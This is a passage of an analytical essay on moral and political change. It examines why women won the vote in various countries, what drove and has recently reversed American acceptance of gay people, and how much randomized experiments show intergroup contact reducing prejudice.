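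The party still has to guess how women would vote. A large suffrage movement can help show which women want the vote and what they care about. Its local branches and volunteers can also bring women to the polls after the reform. A small movement of wealthy women gives the party less evidence of how other women would vote.

Teele's account helps explain some puzzling cases. In Quebec, legislators who had rejected women's suffrage soon accepted it once the Liberal Party hoped to win with women's votes. Conservatives also had reasons to support it, as in Chile, where they expected Catholic women to vote for them. Teele looked at who was in power when 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia enfranchised women, and found a nearly even split between left, center and right.

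In France, the same calculation worked against women. The lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922. The Radicals, a strongly secular party with great influence in the Senate, feared that women would vote as their priests told them to. French women could not vote until the end of the Second World War.

Parties that could not prevent reform often tried to choose which women would benefit. Norway's first national women's suffrage law, in 1907, included only women with property or income. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, although nearly all men could vote at 21.

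This kind of explanation can fit almost anything. If a party supports women's suffrage, one can always say that it must have expected to gain, and if it later loses, that it miscalculated. The theory is more convincing where politicians discussed women's likely votes before the decision, as they did in France and Chile. It also explains little about the 28% of countries where an outside power decided.

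### How much did the suffrage movement matter?

Few legislatures gave women the vote without a movement asking them to. DuBois writes in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that such a movement came first in "the overwhelming number of cases". Teele thinks movements were essential for putting women's suffrage on the agenda. She names Turkey as an exception because women there got the vote without a large local campaign. But she says there are no good data on the size of suffrage movements in different countries over time, so nobody can measure their effect by comparing countries.

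The United States allows a closer comparison, because its states could set their own voting rules. The first big success, in Wyoming in 1869, had little to do with a mass movement. Wyoming was then a thinly settled territory with about six men for every woman, and some of its legislators hoped that giving women the vote would attract settlers and publicity.

Large campaigns often failed. In 1915 male voters in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania all rejected women's suffrage, despite well-organized movements in each state. New York's suffragists kept campaigning. They organized in local election districts and collected signatures from more than a million women who wanted the vote. In 1917 the state's men approved women's suffrage by about 100,000 votes.

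The movement had grown stronger between the two votes, but the country had also entered the First World War, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party organization that dominated New York City, had stopped opposing the reform. The city provided the winning margin. This fits Teele's view that movements and parties have to be considered together. A million signatures gave Tammany's leaders reason to think that women might soon be voting with or without their help, and that it would be unwise to have opposed them.

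Victories in the states also changed national politics. By the end of 1918, women could vote on equal terms with men in 15 states, and members of Congress from those states had to consider women voters when seeking reelection. Congress approved a constitutional amendment the following year. So even where a state's own movement had been weak, giving women the vote there increased the pressure on politicians elsewhere.

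### Jobs, spending and war

Some scholars think that economic development would have brought women the vote in any case. As more women earned their own living, it became harder to argue that a husband or father could represent them. Women's employment may have mattered in the long run, but it doesn't explain well when each country gave women the vote. Przeworski reports that in the first years of the twentieth century, only 1.5% of adult women had non-manual jobs in Sweden, 1.6% in Germany, 2.4% in Denmark and 2.8% in France. France had the highest share but enfranchised women more than twenty years after the other three.

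The frontier version of the economic theory holds that places with few women offered them the vote to attract more of them. It has a similar problem, because although it fits Wyoming, Nevada also had far more men than women in 1870 and didn't give women the vote until 1914.

Przeworski cites studies that found higher welfare spending after women got the vote in the United States and Switzerland. This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that women's suffrage had little effect on redistribution. But Przeworski adds that it does not show that the men who voted for the reform wanted that spending. The studies also did not account for the possibility that places that gave women the vote early were already different.

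War is another popular explanation for extending the vote, both to poor men and to women. The sociologist Max Weber thought that European elites gave ordinary men political power because they needed them as soldiers. Italy, for example, extended the vote to most men in 1912 while its conscripts were fighting in Libya. But Treisman finds that the theory fits only about 5% of democratizations. In Przeworski's data, the size of a country's military never helps predict an extension of the vote, and neither does the army's growth in the following year.

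Aidt and Jensen do find some evidence that war led to reform in Europe. War can lead to reform without any bargain with soldiers, because defeat discredits the government. In November 1918, for example, Germany's army was collapsing and some units were in revolt. Sweden had stayed out of the war, but the revolutions in Russia and Germany frightened its conservatives into accepting full democracy that same year. Treisman cites a review by Mansfield and Snyder of 38 cases in which democracy followed a war. They concluded that the war caused the reform in only five and that the evidence was unclear in another 12.

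Few countries conscripted women, so the usual argument is that women won the vote as a reward for war work. British women worked in munitions factories in large numbers, but many were in their twenties, and the 1918 law excluded women under 30. Norway and Denmark, which did not fight in the First World War, gave women the vote in 1913 and 1915.

In Canada, women's suffrage was directly connected with conscription, but the connection was also partisan. In 1917 the government wanted to win an election on conscription, so it gave the vote to soldiers' wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters, who would probably support sending more men to help the soldiers. It also took the vote away from many immigrants from enemy countries. From 1918, all women who met the same conditions as men could vote in federal elections. The war changed which women a party wanted as voters, much as Teele's theory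 would predict.

### Switzerland: asking the men

Teele notes that in 1848 Switzerland became the first country to give men a lasting right to vote. Women had to wait another 123 years. Giving them the vote nationally required a constitutional change, which had to be approved by a majority of male voters and a majority of the cantons (Swiss states). A party that wanted women's votes therefore had to persuade men who would gain nothing from the change at the next election.

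On 1 February 1959, 67% of the men who voted said no. On 7 February 1971, 66% said yes.

Few countries have such a clear record of ordinary men changing their minds. Younger voters replacing older ones cannot explain the whole shift. Men who reached voting age between the two referendums were perhaps a quarter of the electorate in 1971. Even if all of them had voted yes and older men had voted as they did in 1959, the result would have been close to a tie. Turnout fell, so some opponents probably stayed at home, but the number of yes votes also nearly doubled, from about 324,000 to 621,000.

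It is harder to know whether protesters or political parties persuaded the voters, because the vote totals don't show why people voted as they did. Women had been campaigning for decades, and in 1929 they gave the government a petition with almost 250,000 signatures, which achieved nothing. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's political rights. Women's organizations protested, and in March 1969 about 5,000 people demonstrated in Bern. By 1971 all the governing parties recommended a yes vote.

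Men had also been able to see women's suffrage in practice. Vaud and Neuchâtel gave women the vote in cantonal elections in 1959, Geneva did so in 1960, and several German-speaking cantons followed. Women there voted and held office without the harm to family life that opponents had predicted. This was close to what Anderson calls an experiment in living, although only men decided whether it had succeeded.

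Teele attributes the long delay partly to the caution of Swiss suffragists, who she says were divided by language and canton. Her theory suggests that the vote also came late because the governing parties had little need for new voters. From 1959, the same four parties shared the national government in fixed proportions, whatever the election results.

The referendum was an obstacle, but it need not have caused such a long delay. Colorado's men approved women's suffrage in a referendum in 1893, the same year that New Zealand's parliament did. Persuasion also didn't win over every Swiss canton. In April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton, again refused at their open-air assembly to let women vote in cantonal matters. The country's highest court overruled them that November.

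### Why the routes differed

The difference probably arose mainly because politicians could guess how poor men would vote. Conservatives and property owners expected them to support higher taxes on the rich, so they had strong reasons to refuse them the vote until refusing became dangerous. Women belonged to every class and religion, so parties of the left, center and right could each hope for their support, and sometimes did.

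Poor men could also make threats that women could not, because they could stop work in a whole industry and many had military training. Suffragettes could destroy property, but they were no match for an army, and most women who wanted the vote rejected violence. The women's movement therefore had to make itself useful to a party, or at least make it risky for parties to oppose it.

The contest account explains a good deal about how poor men won the vote, though rulers' mistakes often decided when a regime fell. For women, it explains how the demand arose and became hard to ignore, but the needs of political parties did more to determine when women got the vote. The elite account fits best where a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage, but even there earlier movements had an indirect effect. Since 1950, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the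 same terms, including in countries where few women had campaigned for it.

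## Why did American attitudes to gay people change so fast, and why have they slipped?

The Swiss referendums show that many men changed their minds about women's suffrage, but not why. American attitudes to gay people are easier to study, because pollsters have asked the same questions for decades, sometimes of the same people. A political fight in 1992 and 1993 seems to have started the change, after gay activists had worked for years to make politicians want their support. Personal contact with gay people explains part of the later change. Since 2022 support has slipped, mostly among Republicans, which the usual explanations for the rise did not predict.

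### How much opinion changed

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has interviewed national samples of American adults since 1972. The share who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) examined 483 attitudes that the GSS had tracked for at least ten years. On average, they moved about 8 percentage points between the first and last surveys that included them. Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 47 points, the largest change among the 483.

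It ranks first partly because Rosenfeld counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed as opponents. If he had left them out, answers to several questions about interracial marriage would have changed more. Support for legalizing marijuana has grown about as fast since 1988. Still, very few American opinions change this much. Support for allowing an abortion when a poor woman cannot afford more children, for example, was 49% in 1972 and 44% in 2016.

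The GSS has asked Americans since 1973 whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. For almost twenty years, their answers became slightly more hostile. The share who said "always wrong" was 74% in 1980 and 77% in 1991, but by 1993 it had fallen to 66%. A drop of 11 points in two years is very unusual, because only about one attitude in twenty in the survey moves by even one point a year.

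Support for same-sex marriage then rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Few experts expected this. Rosenfeld recalls that in 2008, when 39% of adults were in favor, opponents had won nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and several leading scholars thought that campaigning for same-sex marriage would do more harm than good.

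### New generations or changed minds?

Younger Americans are more accepting than older ones, so opinion would have shifted somewhat as generations replaced each other, even if nobody had changed their mind. But this replacement is far too slow to explain the shift in the early 1990s. Each year, people who have just turned 18 make up about 2% of American adults. Even if every new adult between 1991 and 1993 had been tolerant and everyone who died had been hostile, the share answering "always wrong" would have fallen by less than 4 points.

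Generational replacement also cannot explain most of the later rise. *A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) cites Pew surveys in which support for same-sex marriage rose from 35% in 2001 to 61% in 2019. Support rose from 32% to 51% among baby boomers, and from 21% to 45% in the generation before them. These generations gained no new members, and although some of their oldest and most hostile members died, most of an increase that large must have come from people who changed their minds.

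The increases of 19 and 24 points in these two generations are not far below the national increase of 26, so the main question is what changed the minds of adults, many of them middle-aged or older.

### The debate over military service

The ban on gay people in the armed forces became an issue in the 1992 presidential election. All five leading Democratic candidates wanted to end it, while the Republican platform promised to keep it. After Bill Clinton won, the argument grew more heated and ended in a compromise, "don't ask, don't tell", which let gay people serve if they hid their sexuality.

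Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2025), in *Coming out in America*, argue that this debate began the change in public opinion by making the public notice and think about gay people more. The timing fits their argument. In an earlier version, *Coming Out in America* (2019), they ran a statistical search for a break in the GSS series without specifying a date in advance, and found one in 1992. The three big television networks' evening news programs carried 55 stories about gay people in 1992 and 105 in 1993, and just over half of the 1993 stories were about the military. In the previous decade, a viewer of all three programs would have seen such a story about once every 20 days.

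British pollsters asked the same question about same-sex relations, and their results show no jump between 1991 and 1993. This makes it less likely that opinion simply changed across the Western world. *Another Issue Comes Out*, an analysis of presidential elections, found that opinions about gay rights began to affect Americans' votes in 1992.

The GSS did not include the question in 1992, so its data cannot show whether opinion moved during the campaign or in the argument that followed. Rosenfeld credits Clinton's campaign promises more than the later argument. Before 1992, he argues, leading politicians and clergy who mentioned gay people had been hostile, and most Americans knew no openly gay person whose example might have contradicted them. Clinton was the most powerful ally the movement had ever had. He later disappointed it by accepting the military compromise and signing a 1996 law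 that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, but opinion kept moving afterward.

The 2025 study also uses a difference-in-differences comparison. Although everyone could watch the national debate, approval of same-sex relationships rose more where people had greater exposure to the gay population, which the researchers measured in several ways. Media attention and campaign contributions also rose more in those places. Growing support for civil liberties in general does not explain the result.

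If this is right, debate and contact with gay people changed attitudes in combination. A news story about gay soldiers probably means more to someone whose brother has just come out. This would also explain why a national event had different effects in different places.

### How the explanation moved away from AIDS

The 2019 version gave the AIDS epidemic a much larger role. By the end of 1992 about 93,000 Americans had died of the disease, most of them gay men. Fernández and colleagues reasoned that AIDS made it harder for gay men to hide and gave them more to gain from organizing. Each person who came out made it easier for others to follow. Marches on Washington drew an estimated 75,000 people in 1979, at least 200,000 in 1987 and at least 800,000 in 1993.

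They tested this idea by comparing states with low and high AIDS rates, measured as cases recorded by 1992 per 100,000 residents. The answers came from 21,727 people in 32 states. In states with low rates, such as Ohio and Kansas, approval of same-sex relationships rose from 15.7% in the 1970s to 26.6% in the years after 1992, or 10.9 points. In states with high rates, such as New York and California, the rise was an estimated 5.5 points, or about 50%, larger. The extra rise appeared only after 1992. During the 1980s, when activists were already mobilizing, approval in the high-rate states fell slightly.

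This estimate was not statistically significant until the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, education and income. Only women seemed to respond to their state's AIDS rate, and the researchers could not explain why. They also acknowledged that a state's AIDS rate reflected how many gay men lived there, how well they had organized and how safe it was to be open.

The summary of the 2025 version does not mention AIDS. It starts from the debate of 1992–93 and replaces the AIDS rate with various measures of exposure to gay people. This claim is more modest and easier to defend. AIDS may still be the reason so many gay people were open and organized by 1992, but the case for that is mainly historical.

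Their view of the political parties changed too. The 2019 version suggested that people may have formed opinions by learning where their own party stood, so elite cues would explain the jump. In that case, Democrats and Republicans should have moved apart when their parties took opposite sides. An intermediate version by Fernandez, in *Coming Out in America*, reports that the gap between them already existed in the mid-1980s and did not grow significantly during the debate. That counts against a simple elite account, in which voters copied their leaders. Politicians seem to have mattered more for bringing the subject to everyone's attention.

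### Activists, television and coming out

The political scientist Jeremiah Garretson independently reached a similar explanation in *The Path to Gay Rights* (reviewed in Reason's *When the Political Became the Personal, Gay Rights Triumphed*), but he puts more weight on activists and personal feeling. In his account, gay neighborhoods in cities such as San Francisco and New York first gave activists a base from which to win over local politicians. The AIDS crisis then pushed unprecedented numbers of people into activism. The protest group ACT UP pressed The New York Times to print more about the epidemic and staged "die-ins" at the agency that approved new drugs. By 1992 gay voters were organized enough for Clinton to court them openly.

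This resembles Teele's explanation of women's suffrage, in which a movement succeeds by becoming useful to a party. It also suggests how contest from below could have mattered even though a decade of protest had no visible effect on national opinion. Protest may have worked indirectly, by giving a major party a reason to take up the cause. The movement did not win by having more money, since Rosenfeld shows that even ten years into the AIDS epidemic, national gay rights groups raised only a tiny fraction of what their opponents did.

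Garretson calls his theory of how individuals changed "affective liberalization". He thinks that people's opinions of a group depend more on their feelings about it than on facts or logic, and that those feelings improve when people get to know its members. In polls for Newsweek, the share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from about 26% in the mid-1980s to 47% in 1994 and around 60% by the end of the 1990s.

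Television may have had a similar effect, since viewers can grow fond of a character much as they do of a colleague. Garretson's chapter *Coming Out, Entertainment Television, and the Youth Revolt* concludes from four sets of survey data that contact in person and on screen explains all the distinctive features of the change, including its size, timing and concentration among millennials. He thinks young people were more receptive because they met openly gay people before their opinions were settled.

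"All" is hard to accept, because tolerance must also lead to contact. Gay people are more likely to come out to friends who they expect will be kind, and television producers are more likely to write gay characters for audiences who will welcome them. The timing is also less clear than Garretson suggests. Newsweek's polls have a gap between 1986 and 1994, so they cannot show whether acquaintance with gay people jumped just before opinion did or grew gradually throughout.

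Garretson also argues that tolerant politicians did not lead the public. People with more exposure to gay people tended to have warmer attitudes toward them, whether or not they paid much attention to political leaders. This is good evidence that people could change their minds without a politician's lead, but it does not show that opinion would have moved in 1992 without a national argument among politicians.

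### Following the same people for eight years

*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) avoided some of these problems by surveying the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. It compared each person's answers only with their own earlier ones, so fixed traits such as upbringing or a tolerant temperament could not distort the results.

Someone who gained a gay friend or relative, or learned that an existing one was gay, became about 20 percentage points more likely to support same-sex marriage. A person's estimated chance of supporting it also rose from 19% when they attended religious services more than once a week to 53% after they stopped going. It rose from 22% without a high school diploma to 46% with a bachelor's degree, although few people in the study changed that much.

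Support in the whole group rose by 13 points. Contact, religious attendance, born-again identity and education together explain about 4 of those points, or 30%. Contact contributed the most, but its contribution was small because the share of people who knew they had a gay friend or relative rose only from 64% to 71%. Multiplying that 7-point rise by an effect of 20 points gives about 1.5 points of extra support.

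Contact probably mattered more in the 1980s and 1990s, when acquaintance was spreading faster. If each new acquaintance had the same effect then, the rise in acquaintance from 26% to 60% in Newsweek's polls would have accounted for about 7 points. The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. A woman whose son comes out may influence a neighbor who knows no gay people, but Lee and Mutz's method would count the neighbor's change as part of the unexplained national trend.

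They also looked for the influence of leaders and found none. Democrats and Black Americans did not shift more than others, as they might have if they were following Barack Obama, who endorsed same-sex marriage in 2012. Catholics did not seem to follow Pope Francis. People in states that had recently legalized same-sex marriage did not shift more than people elsewhere. Support grew faster among Republicans than among Democrats, who had started from a higher level.

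Tolerance could still have led to contact instead of the other way round. Lee and Mutz used a second statistical model that allowed for this and still found an effect of contact. Only an experiment that assigned contact at random could rule out that possibility completely.

### Why attitudes to other groups moved less

Millions of white Americans know Black people, and every man knows women, yet prejudice against both groups seems to have declined more slowly than prejudice against gay people. Kumar and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference.

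The first is that people can hide being gay, and gay people are born into every kind of family. A prejudiced father may love his daughter for twenty years before he learns she is a lesbian. By then he is sure she is a good person, and he has a strong reason to care how others treat her. Racial prejudice, by contrast, can stop a friendship from starting, and in a segregated country many white people have no close Black friends. Sexist men have close relationships with women, but their prejudice shapes how they see those women from the start.

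The father must then apply what he has learned to strangers. Kumar and colleagues think he does so through consistency reasoning, by asking why other gay people deserve worse treatment than his daughter. Rehren and Blunden found little direct evidence for this process. It can also fail if he decides that his daughter is an exception, which psychologists call "subtyping", and goes on disliking other gay people. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is one reason gay people who are white, well-off and conventional have benefited most.

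The second reason is that people tend to believe social groups have a fixed biological essence. This belief worsens prejudice about race and gender because it makes inequality look natural, but it can reduce prejudice against gay people, since someone who was "born this way" did not choose to be gay and cannot be blamed for it. Here too, it is unclear which causes which. A mother who has accepted her gay son may find it comforting to believe that he was born gay.

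These mechanisms would also have existed in 1920, so they do not explain why attitudes changed when they did. Kumar and colleagues add historical conditions, including AIDS, the growth of gay communities in large cities and the example of the civil rights and women's movements. Once gay people began coming out, attitudes changed quickly because they already had ties to people who had not known they were gay, but they first needed a reason to come out.

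It is also uncertain how unusual the change was. Kumar and colleagues rely partly on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "gay" shares a key with "good" or with "bad". On that test, bias about race and gender fell by only about half as much as bias against gay people. But the difference disappears in the preferences that visitors to the same website stated openly. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports that between 2007 and 2024 their average stated preference for straight people over gay people shrank by 86%, while their average stated preference for white people over Black people vanished. People may, however, be more careful about what they admit about race.

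Kumar and colleagues mention a simpler possible explanation that deserves more attention, that straight people lose very little when gay people gain equality. Same-sex marriage does not take a job, a school place or tax money from most of its opponents. This would fit the material account, under which reforms meet less resistance when few people lose by them.

### The decline since 2022

Americans' support for same-sex marriage slid gradually from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 69% in 2024 and 68% in 2025 (Gallup 2025). In May 2026 Gallup found that it was 65%. Moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations fell more suddenly, from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. The largest declines were among Republicans.

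| Group | Support same-sex marriage, 2022 | 2026 | Consider gay relations morally acceptable, 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 65% | 71% | 62% |
| Republicans | 55% | 37% | 56% | 35% |
| Independents | 73% | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Democrats | 87% | 87% | About the same as in 2026 | 81% |

Some of the Republican decline could reflect people changing parties. If supporters of gay rights left the party, support among Republicans would fall even if nobody changed their mind. But party switching cannot explain the fall in national support, because it does not change the national total.

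Charlesworth and colleagues found a similar turn in a much larger dataset, 2.5 million responses that Americans gave on the Project Implicit website from 2021 to 2024. Bias against gay people had fallen for 14 years, and statistical forecasts implied it would keep falling. Instead it rose by 9% on the implicit test and 10% on the direct question. Bias also rose on all six other topics studied: race, skin tone, age, disability, body weight and transgender people.

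These percentages make the overall change look larger than it was. On the direct question, 0 means no preference and 3 means a strong preference for straight people. The average had dropped from 0.61 in 2007 to 0.08 in 2021, so a 10% rise is about 0.01 points. The change was much larger among conservatives, from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals became slightly more favorable to gay people.

The respondents were volunteers, and more female, liberal and educated than the country as a whole. The researchers weighted the answers so that the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics stayed constant. They also separately checked the people sent to the site by a school or employer. The results held up, though weighting cannot correct for every change in who takes an online test. Gallup's surveys, which do not depend on such volunteers, show the same direction of change and the same division between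 left and right.

### Have young people turned against gay rights?

The most surprising result in the Project Implicit data is that bias rose fastest among the young from 2021 to 2024, after falling fastest among them until 2020. Implicit bias against gay people among the youngest respondents more than tripled, though again from a starting point close to zero, rising from 0.02 to 0.07 on the test's scale. Older respondents were still far more biased, going from 0.26 to 0.27. On the direct question, young people slightly preferred gay people to straight people in 2021 but had almost no preference by 2024.

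In *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) dispute the idea that young people are less tolerant than earlier generations. They cite a report that found men born in the 2000s about as supportive of same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and much more liberal than older men. Young women are extremely supportive, and the gap between the sexes is wider in this generation than in any other. Gallup (2024) also found that 72% of the youngest of three age groups considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, compared with 57% of the oldest.

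Both sides can be right, because young Americans are still more accepting than their grandparents but may be less accepting than people their age were in 2020. If men born in the 2000s are only as accepting as men born in the 1980s, acceptance has stopped rising from one generation of men to the next. The teenagers who took the test in 2024 were also mostly different people from those who took it in 2021, so the increase may come as much from new teenagers entering the group as from people changing their minds.

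The two groups also disagree about the cause. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political events and hostile language from leaders made prejudice seem more normal, although they did not test this directly. Cox and colleagues reply that acceptance kept rising throughout Donald Trump's first term and fell only under Joe Biden. They think people saw gay Americans gaining influence and concluded that less remained to be done. Between 2020 and 2025, the share who said the country needed to do more for gay equality fell from 50% to 39%.

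That would explain why fewer people want new measures. It does not explain why fewer people support a right that already exists, let alone why the share of Republicans who find gay relationships morally acceptable has fallen by 21 points. Someone who thinks the campaign for gay rights has achieved its goals has no reason to decide that being gay is wrong. The figures would make more sense if Republicans had come to see gay people as allies of the Democrats. Pew found in 2021 that Republicans expected no group to gain more influence under Biden than gay people.

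### Which explanations allow for a reversal?

The contact account does not predict a decline in support, because people rarely forget that a cousin is gay. By 2016, 87% of Americans said they knew a gay person, which may be why support has held among Democrats and mostly held among independents. But if gay people are born at similar rates into every kind of family, as Kumar and colleagues stress, Republicans should have had about as many gay relatives in 2026 as in 2022. The contact account is compatible with the 18-point fall in Republican support only if many Republicans learned to make an exception for the people they know.

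Education, declining religion and rising wealth don't explain the recent decline in acceptance any better. These slow trends should continue to favor tolerance, especially among the young. Garretson found that people born more recently hold more favorable views in richer countries, but the United States was still rich when attitudes slipped in 2022.

The elite account fits the reversal best. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders attacked programs meant to promote diversity, and it is concentrated among the people most likely to listen to them. Acceptance of people who change gender, a frequent target of those leaders, has dropped from 22% to 5% among Republicans since 2021. Hostility to transgender people may have spread to gay people, or the same messages may have increased hostility to both. However, the elite account explains the earlier rise much less well. In the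 Pew surveys, Republican support for same-sex marriage rose from 23% in 2001 to 44% in 2019, while most of the party's leaders opposed it or avoided the subject.

The contest account allows for a reversal, since opponents can organize too and the more tolerant side isn't guaranteed to keep winning. Kumar and colleagues warned in 2023 that the progress was fragile, citing new state laws and false accusations that gay people were grooming children. The backlash had already begun by then, so the warning was more an observation than a forecast. Because the account is compatible with both a rise and a fall, it needs a way to predict which will happen and when, and no research on gay rights has provided one yet.

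## Does contact between groups reduce prejudice?

Experiments, unlike surveys about gay friends, can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides at random who meets whom. They show that contact usually reduces prejudice, but by much less than psychologists once thought. People also tend to warm more to the individuals they have met than to the rest of the group.

### Allport's four conditions

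The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He expected contact to reduce prejudice under certain conditions: the two groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. The absence of these conditions would explain why slaveholders could live alongside household slaves for decades and still defend slavery.

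Some of the best early evidence came from American public housing (Pettigrew and Tropp 2006, *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*). Two housing projects in Newark put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, while two in New York City assigned apartments without regard to race. Researchers interviewed white housewives in all four. Those in the integrated projects thought more highly of their Black neighbors and were more supportive of interracial housing. The evidence is more convincing than a survey of friendships because the tenants had not picked their neighbors. However, New Yorkers may already have differed from people in Newark.

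### How the estimate shrank

Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies from the twentieth century, covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. On average, people with more contact were about 0.4 standard deviations less prejudiced. If contact caused this difference, it would move a person of median tolerance to about the 66th percentile. The link was stronger in programs designed to meet Allport's conditions but also appeared without them, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential.

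Most of these studies were surveys or field studies without random assignment. Only 36 of the 696 samples in the main analysis, or 5%, came from true experiments. Those samples showed larger effects than the rest, which Pettigrew and Tropp took as a sign that more rigorous research finds more benefit. But the experiments averaged only 82 participants, and small experiments can exaggerate an effect if researchers publish only their successes.

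An experiment with 50 people in each group needs an estimate of about 0.4σ to be statistically significant, while one with 1,000 in each group needs only about 0.09σ. If researchers don't publish insignificant results, the small experiments that are published will therefore report large effects, even if the true effect is close to zero. Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this problem in several ways and mostly found little sign of it. However, one of their tests suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing, and after correcting for them, the overall link between contact and prejudice was not significant.

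*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reviews a 2019 analysis of 27 randomized experiments in which the warning signs were clearer. The average effect was again large, at 0.39 standard deviations, but the less precise experiments reported larger effects. The average was only 0.016 standard deviations in the experiments by three teams that had published a detailed analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterward.

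Lowe therefore started from public registries, where researchers describe their experiments before running them. He identified 53 suitable experiments and found results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as their main ones. The 12 experiments without results may be unfinished, but if contact failed to reduce prejudice in some of them, even his estimates are slightly too high.

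Contact alone had an estimated effect of 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.14, in experiments that compared, for instance, people on mixed sports teams with people on teams from a single group. When contact was combined with something else, such as job training, and the comparison group received nothing, the average effect was 0.13 standard deviations.

*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It analyzes 61 papers on face-to-face contact, registered or not, and finds an average effect of 0.29σ. Correcting for unpublished failures lowers this to 0.24σ. A separate correction, for researchers who try several analyses and report the most favorable, lowers it to 0.17σ.

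| Analysis | Evidence | Average effect | Effect in experiments registered or planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, few of them experiments | About 0.4σ | Not measured |
| 2019 analysis | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39σ | 0.016σ (three experiments) |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08σ alone, 0.13σ bundled | The same |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomized experiments | 0.29σ | 0.15σ |

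The choice of outcomes explains some of the remaining gap between Lowe and Clochard. Clochard includes all the main outcomes reported in an article, while Lowe includes only those the researchers registered as primary. When Lowe applied his rule to 13 experiments Clochard had covered in an earlier version, the average effect dropped from 0.12σ to 0.04σ. Lowe's figure is the better guide to what a new program would achieve, because the researchers could not choose the outcomes after seeing the results. Both analyses find a positive average effect, and Clochard finds few cases in which contact clearly made things worse.

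### Do the conditions matter?

Lowe also looked separately at 14 face-to-face experiments on contact alone that met all four of Allport's conditions. Their average effect on attitudes and behavior toward the whole group was 0.07σ, compared with 0.08σ for all experiments. In the ten that also lasted at least four hours, the average was 0.05σ.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Allport, because it leaves out online experiments, which tended to have much larger effects. In most of those, supporters of rival political parties exchanged text messages. One online experiment that met all four conditions had an effect of 0.47σ. But Lowe found no clear relationship between the number of conditions an experiment met and the size of its effect.

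Varying a condition within a single experiment is more informative. In India, Lowe assigned men from different castes to play cricket either on the same team or against each other. Playing on the same team made them friendlier across caste lines, while playing against each other seemed, if anything, to make them less friendly. In an experiment in Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute task. Some pairs knew that both partners' answers would count equally toward their reward, and others knew that only one partner's would count. Both kinds of pairs became more tolerant at first, but the improvement lasted only where the partners had equal status.

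Common goals and equal status therefore seem to help, though they do not guarantee a large effect. But Clochard found that experiments with stronger common goals tended to have smaller effects. Clochard asked online participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each experiment met the conditions. The ratings for common goals ranged only from 43 to 86, so the analysis compares moderate with strong common goals and does not cover people with opposing goals. The experiments also differed in many other ways. Lowe's cricket leagues are better evidence on this point because he assigned teammates and opponents at random.

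### Football in Iraq and job training in Afghanistan

One of the most successful experiments took place in Iraq, among Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. The political scientist Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that also included Muslims. The players had about 28 hours of contact, and Lowe judges that the teams met all four of Allport's conditions.

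Six months after the program ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than other Christian players to choose to train with Muslims. Away from football, Mousa found no clear evidence that players from mixed teams were more likely to attend a mixed social event, visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul, or donate to a charity that served both groups.

In Afghanistan, Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall studied a vocational training program in which local people learned job skills alongside migrants. It involved more than 300 hours of contact, over ten times as much as the football teams had, and also met all four conditions. Zhou and Lyall compared the local trainees with a control group and found no effect on how they treated migrants or what they thought of them. They still found no effect at least eight months after the program ended. The experiment had 1,276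 participants, enough to detect a modest improvement.

Neither Allport's conditions nor the amount of contact can explain why the football program in Iraq worked and the training course in Afghanistan did not. Lowe wonders whether enjoyment matters. That is plausible, since footballers have a reason to keep playing with good teammates, while trainees have less reason to keep meeting after a course. But the contrast is partly due to what the researchers measured. The most impressive result in Iraq was about playing football with Muslims, and when Mousa looked for wider changes, the results were about as disappointing as those in Afghanistan.

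A third experiment shows how much the apparent effect of contact depends on the comparison group. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned some Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria to a 16-week training course, in either mixed or single-religion classes, and gave others no course. They then asked the men to divide money between themselves and a partner. Men from the single-religion classes favored their own religion more than men who took no course did. Mixed classes can therefore compare well with single-religion ones without reducing prejudice from its original level. Lowe found no general sign that same-group contact does harm, but only five of his experiments could test for it.

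### From one person to the whole group

Contact between groups can explain moral progress only if people who come to like individual members of another group also come to think better of the group as a whole. If a Hindu likes one Muslim colleague but still distrusts Muslims, Muslims in general benefit very little.

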